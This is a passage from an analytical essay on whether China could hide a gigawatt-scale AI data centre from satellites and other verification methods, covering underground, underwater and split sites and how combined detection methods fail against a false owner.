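or 1.4 cubic kilometres, and heat spreads through rock far too slowly to reach that much of it. Removing the heat by air alone would take on the order of a hundred tunnels, each ten metres square. Water is far more practical, because a few large pipes could carry it all. But the pipes have to end at cooling towers, dry coolers or a river, where the observer can look for them. Even Iran's much smaller underground enrichment plant at Fordow had ventilation shafts visible from above, and American bombers aimed at them in June 2025.

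Fordow is also the best-known case of outsiders discovering such a site. Iran built it inside a mountain near the city of Qom to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France exposed it in September 2009, days after Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a new plant. American officials said they had been watching it for years. The IAEA then bought commercial satellite images, which showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Such images had been on sale before the site was exposed, but no independent analyst had publicly identified the tunnels as an enrichment plant.

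Project 816 stayed officially secret for 35 years, and a Chinese submarine base in a sea cave had existed for nearly three decades when the Federation of American Scientists' *Elusive Chinese Submarine Cave* showed it to the public in 2006. Most of that time was before the public could buy sharp satellite images. Fordow was publicly known within about seven years of the first visible work, and more than two years before it began enriching uranium. Fordow is the better guide because a new site in China would face today's satellites, although Iran is smaller and foreign spies have penetrated its nuclear programme deeply.

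Neither Fordow nor Project 816 needed close to a gigawatt of electricity. Fordow's centrifuges probably used roughly 100 watts each, so the whole plant would have drawn a few megawatts at most, hundreds of times less than the AI site. Project 816 would have contained a reactor, which gives off a lot of heat, but its pumps and other equipment would probably have needed only tens of megawatts. Both plants show that a state can hide rooms inside a mountain, but they provide no evidence that it can hide power lines for a gigawatt.

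Sensors near a suspected mountain site might pick up vibrations from pumps and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, because someone has to place the sensors close to the target. Vibration damping could also defeat them.

An underground data centre would be hardest to find in one of the south-western hydropower valleys, where dam builders already dig tunnels, the river can absorb its waste heat, and many power stations are underground. An observer would have to look for a stretch of river that is unexpectedly warm in winter, or for a dam that sends less electricity to the grid than its water flow implies.

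### An underwater site

Chinese companies do put computers on the seabed, but on a tiny scale. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* describes a project by the company Hailanyun about 10 km off Shanghai. Its first phase has 198 racks, enough for 396 to 792 AI servers. If each of the 792 servers drew 10 kW, like a server with eight Nvidia H100s, they would use about 8 MW in total. Chinese reports put this phase lower, at 2.3 MW, and the finished project at 24 MW. Reaching a gigawatt would take about 40 such finished projects.

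The company's earlier project off Hainan began with a pilot in December 2022. In early 2025 it added an 18-metre capsule that holds about 400 servers, according to Chinese state media. At eight chips per server, a site with 460,000 chips would need about 144 of these capsules.

Servers in underwater capsules would need no outdoor fans, because the sea would remove their heat. Microsoft tested a capsule with more than 800 servers off Scotland and found that the water a few metres downstream warmed by only a few thousandths of a degree. Thermal images would therefore show little if the capsules were far apart. But crane ships would have to lower each capsule, and commercial satellites track ships even when their radio beacons are switched off. The capsules would also need thick power cables running to shore or to an offshore wind farm.

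For now, hiding a gigawatt data centre underwater is the least plausible option on the list. Microsoft found that fewer servers broke down in its sealed underwater capsule than on land, but those that do fail are much harder to repair, and a training run spread over half a million chips has failures all the time. Underwater data centres can also be attacked. Scientific American mentions a 2024 study in which certain sounds from underwater speakers could destroy them.

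### Several smaller sites

Splitting the chips among several sites would avoid the need for a gigawatt building, if long-distance training works as well in China as its developers claim. The maximum size of each site would depend on what satellites can find.

Koopmanschap and Barten give the clearest published estimates of how large a data centre can be and still stay hidden. They find that sites without deliberate concealment are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW. A data centre of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. They can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They rate satellites as only partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents and ineffective against one of 10,000.

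A single gigawatt site is well above that range, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are Huawei's. It exceeds the range by even more in power, because Huawei chips need more electricity for the same computing. A gigawatt is ten times the roughly 100 MW at the top of the range. This helps an observer, because power, not computing speed, determines the amount of cooling equipment.

Five sites of 200 MW each would have about 74,000 H100-equivalents apiece, which is within the uncertain range. On the other hand, each extra site is another chance to be caught. If an observer had a 50% chance of finding any one of them, independently of the others, the chance of missing all five would be only

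$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

Finding one data centre would not reveal the other four. The observer might record it as an ordinary 200 MW site and never learn that it was part of a larger group.

Bitcoin mining shows how much computing can stay hidden when it is split across small sites. China banned mining in 2021, but researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that the country still had about a fifth of the world's mining in January 2022, or around 3 GW at the rate bitcoin used electricity then. The estimate relied on miners' internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Mining is easier to hide than AI development because its machines barely need to communicate and can run in any shed with a power supply.

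Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure on their scale, which rests on Clymer's classifier alone, shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not rule out detecting smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public researchers. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that active concealment is under-investigated and that their range for it is very uncertain. The only limit they give above which concealment must fail is a rough bound of a million untraced chips, and a gigawatt site fits under that.

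The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines a treaty between the United States and China, has tried to estimate how much AI computing China could hide. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate that a well-run Chinese project could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 283,000 of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten count today. A gigawatt of Huawei chips would be 1.8% of that total, just above the range.

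That result is less reassuring than it looks because the estimate assumes that the US competently enforces a treaty that doesn't exist, using inspectors and customer records. The range also grows with the world's stock of chips. The same comment puts the project's median estimate for a secret project at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for four gigawatt-scale sites with Huawei chips, although one reply notes that this figure does not yet allow for detection.

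### What "nothing found" means

Public searches have found no secret gigawatt site in China, but none has covered the whole country. The largest catalogue of AI data centres, Epoch AI's, includes an estimated 46% of the world's deployed AI computing (90% interval 30% to 79%). The computing it leaves out is not necessarily hidden.

Most of the rest is missing for mundane reasons. Epoch generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024, gives priority to the largest ones, and began with the United States. It says data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote their paper, Epoch had located only 15% of the world's chips. The two percentages may not have been calculated in quite the same way, but the increase probably came from researchers adding sites rather than owners disclosing them.

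The catalogue covers China much less fully. Horinger, VNET's campus at Ulanqab and Alibaba's Zhangbei site together have about 236,000 H100-equivalents, or 13% of an estimated national stock of 1.8 million. The other 1.56 million would be enough for four sites of a gigawatt each. But they could also easily be spread, without any secrecy, across the 250 or more AI data centres that China had announced or built by mid-2024, at an average of about 6,000 each.

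A hidden gigawatt site's chance of escaping notice could be higher or lower than the 54% that Epoch's 46% coverage might suggest. Epoch is more likely to include a large site than a small one, but a site whose owner is hiding it is harder to find than the average, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Analysts could get part of the answer by having a team search a province without the list of known data centres and counting how many it finds, though the result would apply only to sites that nobody had tried to hide.

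A clean search also says little about places outside it. Suppose an observer believes there is a 10% chance that China has a hidden gigawatt site, and that if there is one, it has a 40% chance of being in Ulanqab or Horinger. A search of both that would find the site 96% of the time comes back empty. The chance that the site exists somewhere is now

$$\frac{0.10 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.04)}{0.10 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.04) + 0.90} \approx 6.4\%$$

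An excellent search of the two best locations has removed only about a third of the original probability, because most possible sites remain unsearched.

### One deception, several failures

Combining several methods should make searchers much less likely to miss the site. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows this idea from anti-money-laundering work. It proposes linking signs such as building permits, electricity use, job advertisements, satellite images and water consumption, so that a pattern appears even if each sign is weak. Most of the data sources it lists are American, but the list includes European satellite images, which also cover China.

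If the methods are independent, the chance that all of them miss the site is the product of their separate chances of missing it:

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1 - d_1)(1 - d_2)\cdots(1 - d_n)$$

where each *d* is one method's chance of detecting it. The rates below are invented. The last column assumes that the site is in a known cluster under another company's name, and that the false description is convincing.

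| Method | Chance of detection, no deception | Chance of detection, false owner |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 70% | 10% |
| Electricity data and power lines | 50% | 10% |
| Permits, tenders and job advertisements | 40% | 10% |
| Insiders | 40% | 40% |
| Chip tracing | 30% | 30% |
| **Chance that all five miss it** | **4%** | **31%** |

Without deception, five mediocre search methods work very well in combination. A false owner makes a miss eight times as likely, because the same cover story explains the building, the power line and the permits. The observer detects the site by all three methods but dismisses it each time.

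An observer who didn't know which situation applied, and thought them equally likely, should expect a 17% chance of missing the site. If the observer started with a 10% chance that the site exists and searched the whole country, a clean result would lower that chance to about 2%. An observer who ignored the possibility of a false owner would lower it to 0.4%.

The example also shows where extra effort would help. If there is no deception, raising the detection rate of satellite images from 70% to 90% cuts the chance of a miss from 4% to about 1%. It doesn't help when the site has a false owner, because sharper pictures still match the cover story. In that case, doubling the success rate of chip tracing to 60% would lower the chance of a miss from 31% to 17%.
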